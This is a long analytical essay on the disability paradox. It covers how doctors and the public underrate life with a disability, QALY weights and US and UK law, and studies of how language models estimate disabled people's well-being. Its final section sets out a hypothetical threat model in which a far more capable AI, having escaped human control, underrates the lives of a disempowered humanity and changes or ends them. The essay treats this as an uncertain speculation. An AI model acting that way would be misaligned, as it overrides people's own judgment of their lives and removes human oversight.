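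A systematic review has linked racial bias to doctors' treatment decisions, and the researchers think it reasonable to expect that bias against disabled people works the same way. This is plausible but unproven. A better test would give doctors case notes that differ only in whether the patient uses a wheelchair, and ask what treatment they recommend.

In interviews, disabled patients have described mistakes their doctors made. Some doctors don't offer women with disabilities a Pap test because they assume these women aren't sexually active. Others assume that a disabled woman with early breast cancer won't mind losing the breast. Some refuse to give a local anaesthetic for a biopsy on the lower leg because they wrongly believe that nobody with a spinal-cord injury can feel pain there. These doctors were wrong about sex, appearance and sensation, and they may or may not also have thought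 the patients' lives were bad.

Money and workload also affect how doctors treat disabled patients. Lagu, Haywood and colleagues (2022) analysed three focus groups in *'I Am Not The Doctor For You'*. Doctors in the groups complained that they were poorly paid for accommodating disabled patients and felt overwhelmed by their legal duties. Some said they had tried to discharge such patients for these reasons. Correcting doctors' estimates of disabled people's lives would do little to relieve these pressures.

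### Life support, ventilators and assisted dying

Low estimates of future quality of life do the most damage in decisions about keeping a patient alive, where they are also hardest to correct. A patient who survives may tell the doctor that her estimate was too low, but if he dies after treatment stops, nobody finds out how he would have rated his life five years later.

Texas law allows a hospital to end life-sustaining treatment against a family's wishes, after a waiting period, if its ethics committee finds the treatment inappropriate. *Surrogate Wars*, an article about such disputes, includes Melvileen Klein's testimony to state legislators about a committee meeting on her mother's treatment. According to Klein, the doctor chairing the meeting said that five simple questions could settle the matter, and he began with "Can your mother feed herself?"

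This is one side's account of one meeting. If it is accurate, the committee treated a physical ability as a measure of whether a life was worth continuing, which the evidence doesn't support. People locked in by ALS generally can't feed themselves, yet more than half of the Polish patients rated their lives above the midpoint of the scale. Stopping treatment can still be right, since some treatments only prolong a painful death. But to decide that, a committee needs evidence about the patient's pain, her prospects and what she would have wanted.

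*Surrogate Wars* also misreports the survey of American doctors. It presents the 82.4% figure as an answer about spinal-cord injury, and it attributes to the same survey two figures on being glad to be alive that match those in the 1994 study of emergency staff.

In the spring of 2020, American states issued rules for rationing ventilators and intensive-care beds if COVID-19 patients outnumbered them. Some rules explicitly excluded people with disabilities. On 28 March the civil-rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services warned that hospitals should not deny care based on stereotypes or assessments of quality of life. Iezzoni and colleagues argue that, before an emergency begins, hospitals should examine the attitudes of doctors on triage teams.

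Suppose two men will die without a ventilator, only one ventilator is available, and both men have the same life expectancy if they recover. One is paralysed and has a 60% chance of surviving on it, and the other is not disabled and has a 50% chance. A hospital that wants to save as many lives as possible gives it to the paralysed man. But if the hospital multiplies each man's chance by his quality of life, rating life with paralysis at 0.8 and life without disability at 1, the paralysed man scores 0.48 and the other man gets the ventilator with 0.50. The paralysed man would get it at any rating above about 0.83, so he could die because the hospital underrated his quality of life by a few hundredths.

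Disability-rights groups such as Not Dead Yet fear that low estimates of patients' quality of life also affect decisions about assisted dying. If a doctor thinks that anyone would want to die in a patient's condition, she may accept a request that she would treat as a sign of depression in somebody else. The worry is strongest where the law doesn't require the patient to be dying. Since 2021, Canada has allowed assisted dying for people with a serious and incurable disability whose natural death isn't reasonably foreseeable, provided at least 90 days pass between the first assessment and the death.

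Supporters can reply, and they are partly right, that the doctor's opinion of a patient's life doesn't matter because the patient decides. But a man paralysed a month ago may know little more about the third year of paralysis than the emergency staff did. In the panel studies any recovery took years, so 90 days seems short.

A woman who has lived with a condition for ten years and wants to die knows from experience what it is like. Dismissing her report because it is gloomy would be as much a testimonial injustice as dismissing a cheerful one. The wish to die was uncommon even among the locked-in patients in the French survey. None of this shows how often a doctor's low estimate has led to a death that better information would have prevented.

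### Who supplies the numbers

An official who manages a health budget has to decide, without meeting the patients, whether a million pounds would do more good spent on dialysis or on hip replacements. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) let her compare the two because they measure length and quality of life on a single scale.

The health-state utility in a QALY usually comes from patients, who describe their condition, and members of the public, who judge how bad it would be. The National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, explains the procedure in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019), using the most common questionnaire, the EQ-5D. Patients report on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the oldest version, they choose one of three levels for each, from no problems (1) to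 extreme problems (3). Someone with no trouble moving or washing, some trouble with usual activities, some pain, and extreme anxiety gets the code 11223.

Researchers ask a sample of the public to value some of the 243 possible codes, often with the time trade-off, and use a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. The respondents see only a short description of each health state, so they can make any of the mistakes that outsiders make.

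*Disability and Health State Utility Values* cites a systematic review that found most QALYs use weights from the general population. The general population includes disabled people, as defenders sometimes point out, but too few have any one condition to change the average much. If one respondent in a hundred were on dialysis and valued life on dialysis at 0.52, while everyone else valued it at 0.32, the average would be 0.322.

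The Council also objects to the questionnaire. The three answers about mobility are "no problems in walking about", "some problems in walking about" and "confined to bed", and none of them describes someone who gets around well in a wheelchair. Two conditions with the same code also get the same value, even if one group of patients cares most about relieving pain and the other cares more about anxiety. The questionnaire doesn't cover ramps, transport or personal assistance either.

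### Dialysis on two different weights

Members of the public valued life on dialysis at 0.32, while patients valued it at 0.52. Suppose a health service can either pay for dialysis that gives a patient ten more years or spend the same money on another programme that yields 4 QALYs. Dialysis yields fewer QALYs than the other programme if the service uses the public's value (10 × 0.32 = 3.2), but more if it uses the patients' value (10 × 0.52 = 5.2).

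The disadvantage reverses when the treatment is a cure. If people who would live ten years on dialysis instead live those years in full health, the gain is 10 × (1 − 0.32) = 6.8 QALYs using the public's weight but only 4.8 using the patients'. A cure adds less on the patients' weight because they rate life on dialysis higher.

Low estimates can affect whether a treatment is judged good value for money. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which makes that judgment about new medicines for the health service in England, raised its limit to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY in April 2026 (NICE, 2026). The table assumes an invented price of £170,000 per patient for each treatment and leaves out the discount that economists apply to future years.

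| Treatment | QALYs, public's weight | QALYs, patients' weight | Cost per QALY, public's weight | Cost per QALY, patients' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years on dialysis | 3.2 | 5.2 | £53,100 | £32,700 |
| A cure for someone facing ten years on dialysis | 6.8 | 4.8 | £25,000 | £35,400 |

If a health budget uses the public's rating of life on dialysis, dialysis costs far too much for the benefit it gives, and the cure is very good value. Patients rate that life higher, and using their rating brings dialysis within the spending limit and puts the cure just over it.

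The two QALY figures for each weight add up to ten, so changing the weight raises one treatment's figure and lowers the other's by the same amount. Campaigners who want health services to use the ratings of contented dialysis patients therefore have to accept that transplants will look less valuable. The effect is probably reversed for pain. People in pain rated it as worse than outsiders did, so using their ratings would make pain relief look more valuable and extending a painful life look less valuable.

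It isn't clear that either patients or outsiders are right about both treatments. Patients know what life on dialysis is like, which favours using their quality-of-life weight when judging whether that life is worth prolonging. But the gain from a cure also depends on how good life would be without the disease, and the dialysis patients who reported their moods seem to have overestimated that.

### The disability-rights case

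The Council's main complaint would apply even if the weight were perfectly accurate. Suppose a paralysed woman and a non-disabled woman both catch pneumonia, and the same antibiotic would give each of them ten more years. If life with paralysis really has a utility of 0.8, saving the paralysed woman is worth 8 QALYs and saving the other is worth 10. The paralysed woman is already disabled, and her treatment also counts for less because of it. Ari Ne'eman, a disability-rights advocate whom the Council quotes, gives the example of a calculation in which a year of an autistic person's life is worth 80% of a year of anyone else's.

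Correcting outsiders' estimates reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it, unless the corrected weight is 1. The objection is therefore moral as well as factual. Someone can believe that paralysis usually makes life somewhat worse and still think a paralysed woman has an equal claim to an antibiotic.

The Council also points to other countries, mainly Britain, where health services that use QALYs have refused to cover some drugs, including treatments for Alzheimer's disease and cystic fibrosis. These refusals are weaker evidence of discrimination than they look, because a drug can be refused on price alone. A medicine that gave someone one extra year in perfect health for £100,000 would far exceed NICE's cost limit, even with no disability weight in the calculation. NICE reports that it recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, although that figure doesn't show how many of the recommendations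 cover only some patients.

In the United States, the Council found little public evidence of how much private insurers rely on QALYs, because most insurers do not make these decisions in public. It recommended that Congress prohibit QALYs in Medicare and in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes that also pays for much of disabled people's care. Officials could instead use cost-benefit analysis or multi-criteria analysis, in which they list a treatment's benefits separately and decide how much each one counts.

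These alternatives don't remove the problem. A committee that lists "greater mobility" as a benefit must still decide how much mobility matters, and cost-benefit analysis requires somebody to put a price on it. The Council admits that many of the alternatives could also discriminate, and that no single one does everything QALYs do.

### Replies from health economists

The usual argument for public weights is that everyone contributes to the health service and anyone may fall ill, so healthy people are in effect buying insurance, and buyers normally choose their own cover. The argument is persuasive when the question is how much people care about walking compared with freedom from pain, but much less so when the public is mistaken about a fact. Someone buying fire insurance is entitled to decide how much risk to bear, but would want to know how often houses burn down. A sensible compromise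 would be to tell respondents what patients report and how much people adapt before asking them to value any health state.

A second defence is that when the budget is fixed, spending on one patient leaves less for others. Money that funds dialysis at £53,100 per QALY could have bought more than twice as much health if spent on treatments costing £25,000 per QALY. The people who go without are hard to identify, and many of them will be disabled too. After the Council published its findings, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, agreed that nobody should use cost-effectiveness analysis to discriminate, but objected that discarding measures of quality of life means rejecting "patients’ lived experience". That is a good reason to measure quality of life, but a rather poor defence of using weights from people who haven't lived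 with the condition.

Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) tested the charge of discrimination more directly in *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*. They worked through five theoretical scenarios, then examined 11 published analyses that made it possible to compare disabled and non-disabled patients. In nine of the 11, the treatment gained more QALYs or was better value for the disabled group. They conclude that such analyses do not appear to inherently disadvantage disabled patients.

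The result shows that disabled patients don't always lose. They have more room for improvement, so a treatment that improves their health can score very well. But 11 analyses are few, and a favourable average doesn't help the paralysed woman with pneumonia, whose treatment extends her life without changing her disability. We also can't tell from the two groups' totals whether the weights behind them are accurate.

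ICER now uses a second measure alongside QALYs, the equal value of life years gained. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Tuft's Joshua Cohen Talks About Quality-Adjusted Life Years* describes this measure as counting added years of life regardless of their quality. Under it, the two women with pneumonia would count equally, and ten more years on dialysis would be worth as much as ten more years of anyone's life.

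Valuing all added years equally means that some real improvements aren't counted. Suppose one drug gives a patient ten more years on dialysis, and another gives him ten more years without needing it. The equal-value measure scores them the same, although he would surely prefer the second. PIPC, a campaign group that opposes QALYs, acknowledges that the measure gives less value to improving quality of life in the added years. For treatments that don't lengthen life, the measure produces the same result as QALYs, so the dispute over whose weights to use remains.

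The equal-value measure also gives inconsistent totals when a health service makes two decisions in a row. If the service first keeps a man alive on dialysis for ten years, it scores 10. If it then appraises a cure for those same years separately, the cure adds 4.8 on the patients' weight, for a total of 14.8. Saving a healthy man for ten years would score only 10, although both men end up with the same ten healthy years. QALYs give 10 in both cases, with the first man's total made up of 5.2 for dialysis and 4.8 for the cure. QALYs are consistent, but they value disabled people's survival less. For decisions about saving lives, that seems a worse fault than the equal-value measure's inconsistency.

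### The law in the United States

American law restricts the use of QALYs but does not ban them. According to a resolution by the disability-rights group NCIL, Oregon tried in the 1990s to use them to decide what its Medicaid programme would cover, and federal authorities found that the plan violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, quoted in a letter to the government from the allergy charity AAFA (2023), bars Medicare from using a QALY threshold to decide coverage or payment. Under another provision, quoted by the kidney patients' group AAKP, officials negotiating Medicare drug prices may not use evidence in a way that treats extending a disabled person's life "as of lower value" than extending a non-disabled person's.

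The broadest rule is HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities*, which took effect on 8 July 2024 and applies to organisations that receive the department's money. It covers medical treatment decisions and the methods payers use to assess value. According to The Hertel Report's *HHS Rule Strengthening Protections Against Disability Discrimination*, the department accepts that these methods can help control costs but prohibits discriminatory uses, such as placing a lower value on extending disabled people's lives.

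A state programme that refused dialysis because ten years of it came to only 3.2 QALYs would clearly risk breaking this rule. Using the patients' figure of 5.2 might not help, since it also counts each added year as less than a full year. It is less clear how the rule applies to a cure, where the weight measures an improvement in quality of life and nobody's survival counts for less. AAFA had urged the department to go beyond life extension, as it thought the 2010 law already did.

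The federal government has since cut back other parts of the 2024 rule. HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives organisations more time to make their websites and apps accessible. A separate HHS proposal would revise how the rule treats gender identity disorders. In September 2026 the government settled *Texas v. Kennedy*, a lawsuit by several states. According to *Disability policy this week*, in the newsletter sickofthis, the settlement voids regulations on serving disabled people in the most integrated setting but leaves the underlying statute in place.

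None of these changes concerns treatment decisions or value assessment, so the provisions on those subjects appear to remain in force as of October 2026. It is less certain that officials will enforce them. In a memo published in June, the Justice Department denied that the federal government has any obligation to enforce a 1999 Supreme Court decision on disabled people's right to live outside institutions.

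The House passed a wider ban on party lines in February 2024, but it did not become law. Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House* reports that a leading Democrat called the bill a "Trojan horse" for undermining cuts to drug prices. The U.S. Congress' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) would cover all federal health programmes and Medicaid, but by June 2026 Congress had recorded no action beyond sending it to committee. Former members of Congress from both parties complain in Roll Call's *Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities* (2026) that Medicaid and the veterans' health system can still use QALYs.

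Many disabled people sincerely want the ban, but the Democrat's suspicion is still worth taking seriously because drug companies also benefit if a government can't easily argue that a medicine is poor value. A ban on QALYs could both protect a disabled patient's access to a drug and raise its price.

### Weights in Britain and Sweden

NICE still relies on weights from the public. Its existing set is based on answers collected in the early 1990s. In April and May 2026, NICE (2026) consulted on replacing it with a new set for a version of the EQ-5D that has five levels of severity instead of three. NICE expects the new weights to better reflect how people in Britain think about health today, but the people answering will still mostly be imagining the conditions they value.

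Sweden's medicines-pricing agency, TLV, by contrast, adopted guidelines in 2003 that favor weights from people who are in a given state of health over weights from people who have only had it described to them. In 2014 a team led by the health economist Kristina Burström published Swedish weights for the EQ-5D, calculated from people's valuations of their own current health.

If the dialysis figures are typical, the Swedish approach makes it easier to justify drugs that keep disabled people alive and harder to justify drugs that cure them. A company selling a cure would therefore prefer British weights, while a patient who expects to stay on dialysis and mainly wants to live longer would do better with the Swedish ones.

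## How current AI systems estimate the well-being of disabled and ill people

Some doctors now consult large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing, and some researchers have proposed using them to supplement surveys. A language model has no body, so any estimate it gives of well-being with a condition is an outsider's. But its training text probably includes both the public's fears about paralysis and what paralysed people have written about their lives, so it's hard to predict whether its estimates will be closer to the public's view or to that of paralysed people.

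Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would compare models' estimates of disabled people's well-being to those people's own ratings. Researchers have instead tested how well models predict the life satisfaction of the general population, how they answer questions that mention a disability, and how they write in a disabled person's voice. Most of the models they tested came out in 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

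### Predicting the life satisfaction of 64,000 people

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues ran the largest test in *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025). They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey (2017–2022) and used each person's answers to write a short profile, with details such as age, education, job, income, health and trust in the police. They asked four models to predict from the profile alone how satisfied the person was with life, on a scale from 0 to 10, and compared each prediction with the person's own answer.

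As a benchmark, they used ordinary regression, which weights each fact to best fit people's answers. They fitted it on 80% of the sample and tested it on the rest.

| Method | Released | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | – | 1.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 1.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | late 2024 | between 1.57 and 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 1.80 |

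The best models were 0.20 points worse than regression and the worst was 0.43 points worse, which the researchers compare to the effect of unemployment or marriage on life satisfaction. Regression had a large advantage because it used answers from about 51,000 people in the same survey, which the models didn't have. So the comparison mainly shows how much a predictor could improve by weighing the facts in the profiles correctly. Even regression missed by 1.37 points on average, which means that much of what makes people satisfied isn't in the profiles.

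Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the same regression on the models' predictions and on people's real answers to find out which facts the models weighed wrongly. Poor health goes with lower life satisfaction in the real answers, but the models exaggerated the drop. They also exaggerated the effect of unemployment and gave too little weight to income and to how free people feel to run their own lives.

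A model's errors about health and freedom can add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that poor health lowers satisfaction by 1 point and a strong sense of freedom raises it by 1.5, while the model subtracts 1.5 for poor health and adds only 0.8 for freedom. A woman in poor health who runs her life as she likes, and would otherwise score 6, actually scores 6.5, but the model predicts 5.3. Some disabled people presumably resemble her, such as Sarah in Dublin, who told her carers to make an appointment.

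The survey asked people to rate their health, and none of the facts listed in the study was about disability. A man who has used a wheelchair for twenty years may rate his health as very good, and his profile would then contain nothing about his disability that could lower the prediction. The exaggerated penalty therefore applies to people who rate their health as poor, only some of whom are disabled. The penalty is also a gap between healthy and unhealthy people, so a model can exaggerate it by rating healthy people too high or unhealthy people too low.

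Within those limits, the finding is fairly strong, because the models gave health even more weight than the survey did. The survey may itself overstate how much health matters, since someone in a gloomy mood will probably rate both her health and her life lower than she otherwise would.

However, the models overestimated life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted that people there would be at least as satisfied as similar Americans, although they reported much lower satisfaction. All four models and regression were least accurate for people who rated their lives 4 or lower, probably because a predictor without enough information tends to guess near the middle. The predictions may therefore overestimate the well-being of people who are ill and miserable.

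### An experiment with unicorns and dinosaurs

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were following associations between words. For example, people often write about education as a path to success, so a model may overestimate education's effect on life satisfaction, which is small once researchers account for income, health and marriage.

The researchers tested this with invented facts. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the set-up in more detail. The researchers had another AI model write fake studies claiming, for instance, that listening to unicorn voices every day raises life satisfaction and that having a dinosaur companion lowers it. They put the studies into the models' prompts and asked for predictions about people who did either activity. They also asked about five activities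 that no study mentioned, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet, ordered by how close their wording was to the unicorn activity or the dinosaur one.

GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama predicted smoothly lower satisfaction along the series as the wording of the activities became more like the dinosaur. When the researchers swapped which activity the fake studies praised, the slope reversed. Fake studies on unrelated subjects produced no slope. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but too little to distinguish from chance.

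The researchers conclude that the models treat similar wording as if it had a similar meaning. The models clearly do apply findings to similar-sounding cases, but this may not be a mistake. A person who had read only that unicorn voices are good for you and dinosaur voices are bad would probably also guess that dragon voices are bad. The experiment also didn't involve health. Word associations could plausibly explain the exaggerated penalty, since people mostly write about illness when it is going badly, but nobody has shown that they cause it.

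When Claude was told in the prompt that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan countries than elsewhere, its predictions for the four African countries became more accurate but were still too high. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, although the prompt hadn't mentioned that region. A user could likewise tell a model what dialysis patients report about their moods before asking about dialysis, but would need to check whether this might also raise its estimates for Huntington's disease.

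### Questions that mention a disability

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested whether models answer differently when a question mentions a disability. They wrote 234 ordinary questions, such as how parents can support their children's education at home, and adapted each to nine types of disability, for example by asking how parents can support children with vision impairments. They put the resulting 2,106 pairs to 21 models released between April 2024 and March 2025. One program scored the tone of each answer by counting positive and negative words, another scored how favourably it portrayed people, and a separate language model judged its quality.

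Panda and colleagues counted a pair as worse if the answer about disability scored at least 5% lower. Tone was worse in 50% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model, and quality in 23% to 57%. But even if mentioning a disability made no difference and scores simply varied from one answer to the next, nearly half of the pairs could count as worse. An answer about mental disorders will also contain more gloomy words than one about homework, even if the model is not biased. The researchers did find differences too large to be chance when they tested the average scores of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on visual impairment.

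The mistakes in Llama's answers are more informative than the percentages. Llama suggested wheelchair accommodations for people with visual impairments and Braille for people with hearing impairments. A disabled person who relies on such answers will get poor advice, but the answers don't estimate how good her life is.

*Common Sense or Ableism?* (Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the multiple-choice questions that developers use to test models' common sense assume a healthy, non-disabled person. One question asks what a person would avoid by eating a light breakfast before work, and the official answer is a full stomach. For someone with long COVID, who often has digestive trouble, indigestion may be a better answer. Five of the researchers, some of them disabled, checked 900 questions for answers that would become very unlikely if the person were autistic, had long COVID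 or had impaired vision. Disabled researchers flagged about 15% of the questions.

GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 (August 2025) were poor at spotting these questions and at changing their answers when told about the disability. On a measure where guessing gives 50%, they scored between 34% and 70%, and GPT-5 did no better than the older models. These poor results may partly reflect disagreement between the researchers who labeled the questions. A question counted if either of the two researchers with the relevant disability flagged it, and the questions that both flagged made up at most 2% of any set, for every disability.

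These failures are relevant because estimating someone's well-being requires some idea of how a condition changes an ordinary day. But they don't show whether an estimate would be too high or too low. A model that overlooks digestive trouble might well rate life with long COVID too highly.

In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini play four characters working together on a task, one of them autistic. They ran 120 simulations and interviewed each character afterwards. The model's answers presented the autistic characters as struggling and the others as responsible for accommodating them. The researchers object that autistic and non-autistic people both have difficulty understanding each other.

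### Posts that are too cheerful

Some models also make disabled people sound much happier than they do in their own writing. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2025), in *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities*, asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) and Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023) to imagine being disabled and write a social media post introducing themselves. Some prompts named autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. The researchers compared the 1,080 generated posts with about 1,250 real Reddit posts by people who described themselves as disabled.

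| Posts | Tone | Signs of depression |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the models | 96% to almost 100% positive | none for GPT-4o mini, one post for Mixtral, 4% (all moderate) for Gemini |
| Written by disabled people on Reddit | 53% negative | 26% moderate, 20% severe |

GPT-4o mini wrote one post in the voice of a blind person who is proud to belong to the blind community and advocates for inclusion. A real post from someone born blind describes being very insecure in high school and hating every blind person there.

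The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models and most disabled people. About a sixth of the real posts came from a forum about depression, and people often write on such forums because something has gone wrong. The prompts asked for an introduction, which most people would make cheerful. Bombieri and colleagues also didn't ask the models to write as people without disabilities, so the models may sound this cheerful whoever they write as. Still, posts written as a depressed person should usually show some sign of depression, and none of GPT-4o mini's did.

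GPT-4o mini exaggerated how much poor health lowers life satisfaction in one study and wrote almost uniformly happy posts in the other. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A profile that includes "poor health" resembles text about unhappy people, so the model predicts low satisfaction. A request to introduce oneself as a blind person resembles a request for an advocacy post, and developers train their models to be polite about minorities, which probably makes the posts even more upbeat. Politeness training may improve the tone of a model's writing without changing its estimates of life satisfaction.

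People may call a wheelchair user inspiring while privately thinking they couldn't bear to be her. Park and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT gave similarly mixed judgments. It compared two CVs that were identical except for a mention of disability in one, and it often overpraised the CV with the mention while playing down the candidate's experience in the same answer.

Either error could harm disabled people. Someone who set priorities using the models' numbers might underestimate the well-being of a contented woman with a chronic illness, and readers learning about blindness from the models' posts might never hear of the insecure teenager. Averaging the two kinds of output wouldn't help, because neither reflects how much disabled people differ from one another.

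### Choosing between lives

No published study seems to have used a language model to produce health-state utilities, for example by having it answer time trade-off questions. The nearest equivalent, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), gave GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and about 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers randomly varied details such as income, age at death, hardship at work and whether the story mentioned good health before the final illness.

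GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The researchers estimated that it matched the majority preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. Its choices also implied values for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work that were within 50% of those implied by people's choices. The results for good health were too imprecise to compare, and none of these details was specifically about disability.

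The public valued life on dialysis at 0.32 and patients valued it at 0.52, so even a model that matched the public's utility estimates perfectly would reproduce the public's error, if it is one. That might satisfy researchers who want a cheaper way to survey the public, but it would not help anyone find out what dialysis is like.

Abdel Haq and colleagues collected GPT-5.4's choices before anyone had published the human results, so the model couldn't have learned them. A test on disability would need the same precaution. The finding that 86% of people with quadriplegia rated their quality of life average or better was published in 1994, and a model asked about quadriplegia might repeat it. The same model might still give a low score to an unnamed man in Ohio who can't move his arms or legs. Researchers could ask both questions and compare the answers with new ratings from disabled people.

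### Predicting what patients want

A doctor usually needs to know what one patient wants rather than what the average person would choose. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* describes a test of GPT-4, first released in March 2023, on 50 synthetic patients that researchers built from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, limits on health and cost. In two of the experiments, GPT-4 was asked to predict 20 choices that the researchers had held back. This tests whether a model can continue a pattern of choices, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that it can predict how a patient would feel after treatment, or the preferences of a patient who has made no choices yet.

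*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether models change their advice when a patient says what she wants. It gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro (all late 2025) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) two cases, one of a cancer patient on chemotherapy and one of a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. In some versions the patient stated a preference, such as caring more about quality of life than length of life. Each model recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

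The models acknowledged the patient's wishes every time but changed their ratings by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu calls this 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but that shift is 4 points, so the range is 13% to 27%, and his own index gives the same result. Eight of the preferences should have moved the rating in a particular direction. Gemini's ratings moved in that direction for only five of them, while DeepSeek's did for all eight.

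A small shift isn't necessarily wrong, since a patient who puts comfort first may still need her chest pain investigated. Claude's and Gemini's recommendations also started at 2 on average, so they had little room to become less aggressive. The study can't reliably rank the models, because it used only two cases, collected one answer per question and had the models grade their own recommendations.

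When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 3.5 on average, compared with 2 for Claude and Gemini. This difference may matter more for patients who can't say what they want, such as someone with advanced dementia. The study didn't describe either patient as disabled, so it remains unknown whether mentioning paralysis or dementia would make the models recommend less treatment.

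## Whether a far more capable AI would underrate the lives of a diminished humanity

Patients and doctors can ignore a language model's account of life with an illness. Some researchers worry about a future in which AI systems run most of the economy and most institutions, and people can no longer ignore them. Humanity would then be diminished, meaning it had lost much of its power, work or abilities while AI systems far exceeded it. If those systems judged human lives the way healthy people judge life on dialysis, they might think people were much worse off than people themselves believed.

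*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could reach this state without a sudden takeover. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI does that work better, firms and states have less reason to provide what people want. In the milder version, people stay rich through investments or a basic income but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher version, they struggle to afford necessities. One critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress.

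The disability paradox is mainly relevant to the milder version of a diminished humanity. If people can't afford food, an AI that thinks their lives are going badly is right.

### The argument in steps

Nobody appears to have published an argument from the disability paradox to the behaviour of AI systems. Pieced together from the surveys and from what various people have written about AI, it would go like this:

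1. People without a serious disability or illness usually expect life with it to be worse than the people living it report. The surveys support this for most of the conditions researchers have studied.
2. A far more capable AI would be an outsider to human life, especially to the lives of people who had lost their power and work. This is an inference.
3. The AI would therefore underrate those lives. This is also an inference, though the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has imagined an AI that arrives at a low estimate for other reasons.
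4. The AI would be able to act on its estimate without people's agreement. Kulveit and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton both take a loss of human control seriously, though neither connects it to low estimates.
5. The AI would use that power to change, replace or end human lives that people wanted to keep as they were. Metzinger describes a case like this but doesn't predict it.

The conclusion is much less certain than the first step. If each of the last four steps had an even chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 6%. That figure only illustrates how quickly doubts add up, since nobody knows the real probabilities.

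The first step also applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because outsiders don't underrate every kind of life. They rated pain as less bad than people in pain did. They seem to underrate a life when its loss is easy to picture, such as losing the use of one's legs. Losing work and political influence is also easy to picture, which makes a low estimate more likely than a high one, but this extends a pattern from a handful of medical conditions to a quite different kind of loss.

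### Four routes to a low estimate

An AI can't lose its legs and may not dread paralysis, so it won't necessarily misjudge lives for the same reasons people do. It could still rate human lives low because it learned from human writing, compares people with itself, focuses on what they have lost, or values achievement and control most.

Human writing already affects how models treat disability. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) cites findings that models attach unwarranted sentiment to disability terms, and that the harm often comes from assumptions in everyday text rather than open hostility. Current models also exaggerate how much poor health lowers life satisfaction. Disabled people's accounts of their own lives could correct some of this, but no such accounts exist of life in a world run by AI, because nobody has lived in one. Everything an AI could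 learn about such a life from today's text is an outsider's estimate, and much of it is fiction about people made useless by machines.

Even an AI that knew a great deal about people could underrate their lives by comparing human abilities with its own. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom observe that people can only live so long and feel so much joy, and that they need a complicated set of conditions to flourish. Conscious machines might not have these limits. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers whether some beings might matter more than humans, either because they have far more of whatever makes humans matter or because they have capacities we can't conceive of.

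A mind that could enjoy music a thousand times more than any human might think even the best day of a human life offers little. It could be right that its own days were better, but it would be wrong to infer that the human's day was bad, just as a concert pianist would be wrong to pity everyone who plays for fun.

An AI might also dwell on what people had lost. Carers of people with dementia tend to compare the patient with the person he used to be, and they rate his life lower than he does. An AI in 2150 could have detailed archives of what people decided, built and were paid for in 2026, and it might begin its assessment of their descendants with everything the descendants no longer did. The evidence that focusing on losses distorts estimates is mixed, though, since exercises meant to widen people's attention mostly failed to raise their ratings of life with a disability.

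The last way an AI might come to underrate these lives is by adopting a standard that prizes achievement and control. Kulveit and colleagues write that losing the ability to direct economic resources would be "an enormous loss of human potential", even if quality of life never fell below today's level. The standard that leads people to give this warning could also lead an AI to put a low value on comfortable lives without influence. But one could think it a disaster for humanity to lose its power without thinking that the people born afterwards have bad lives, just as Barnes holds that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled isn't.

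| Route to a low estimate | Would greater capability correct it? |
|---|---|
| Judgments learned from human text | Mostly, if the AI checks them against what people report |
| Comparison with the AI's own abilities | No, if the AI already knows how people feel and still ranks their lives as poor |
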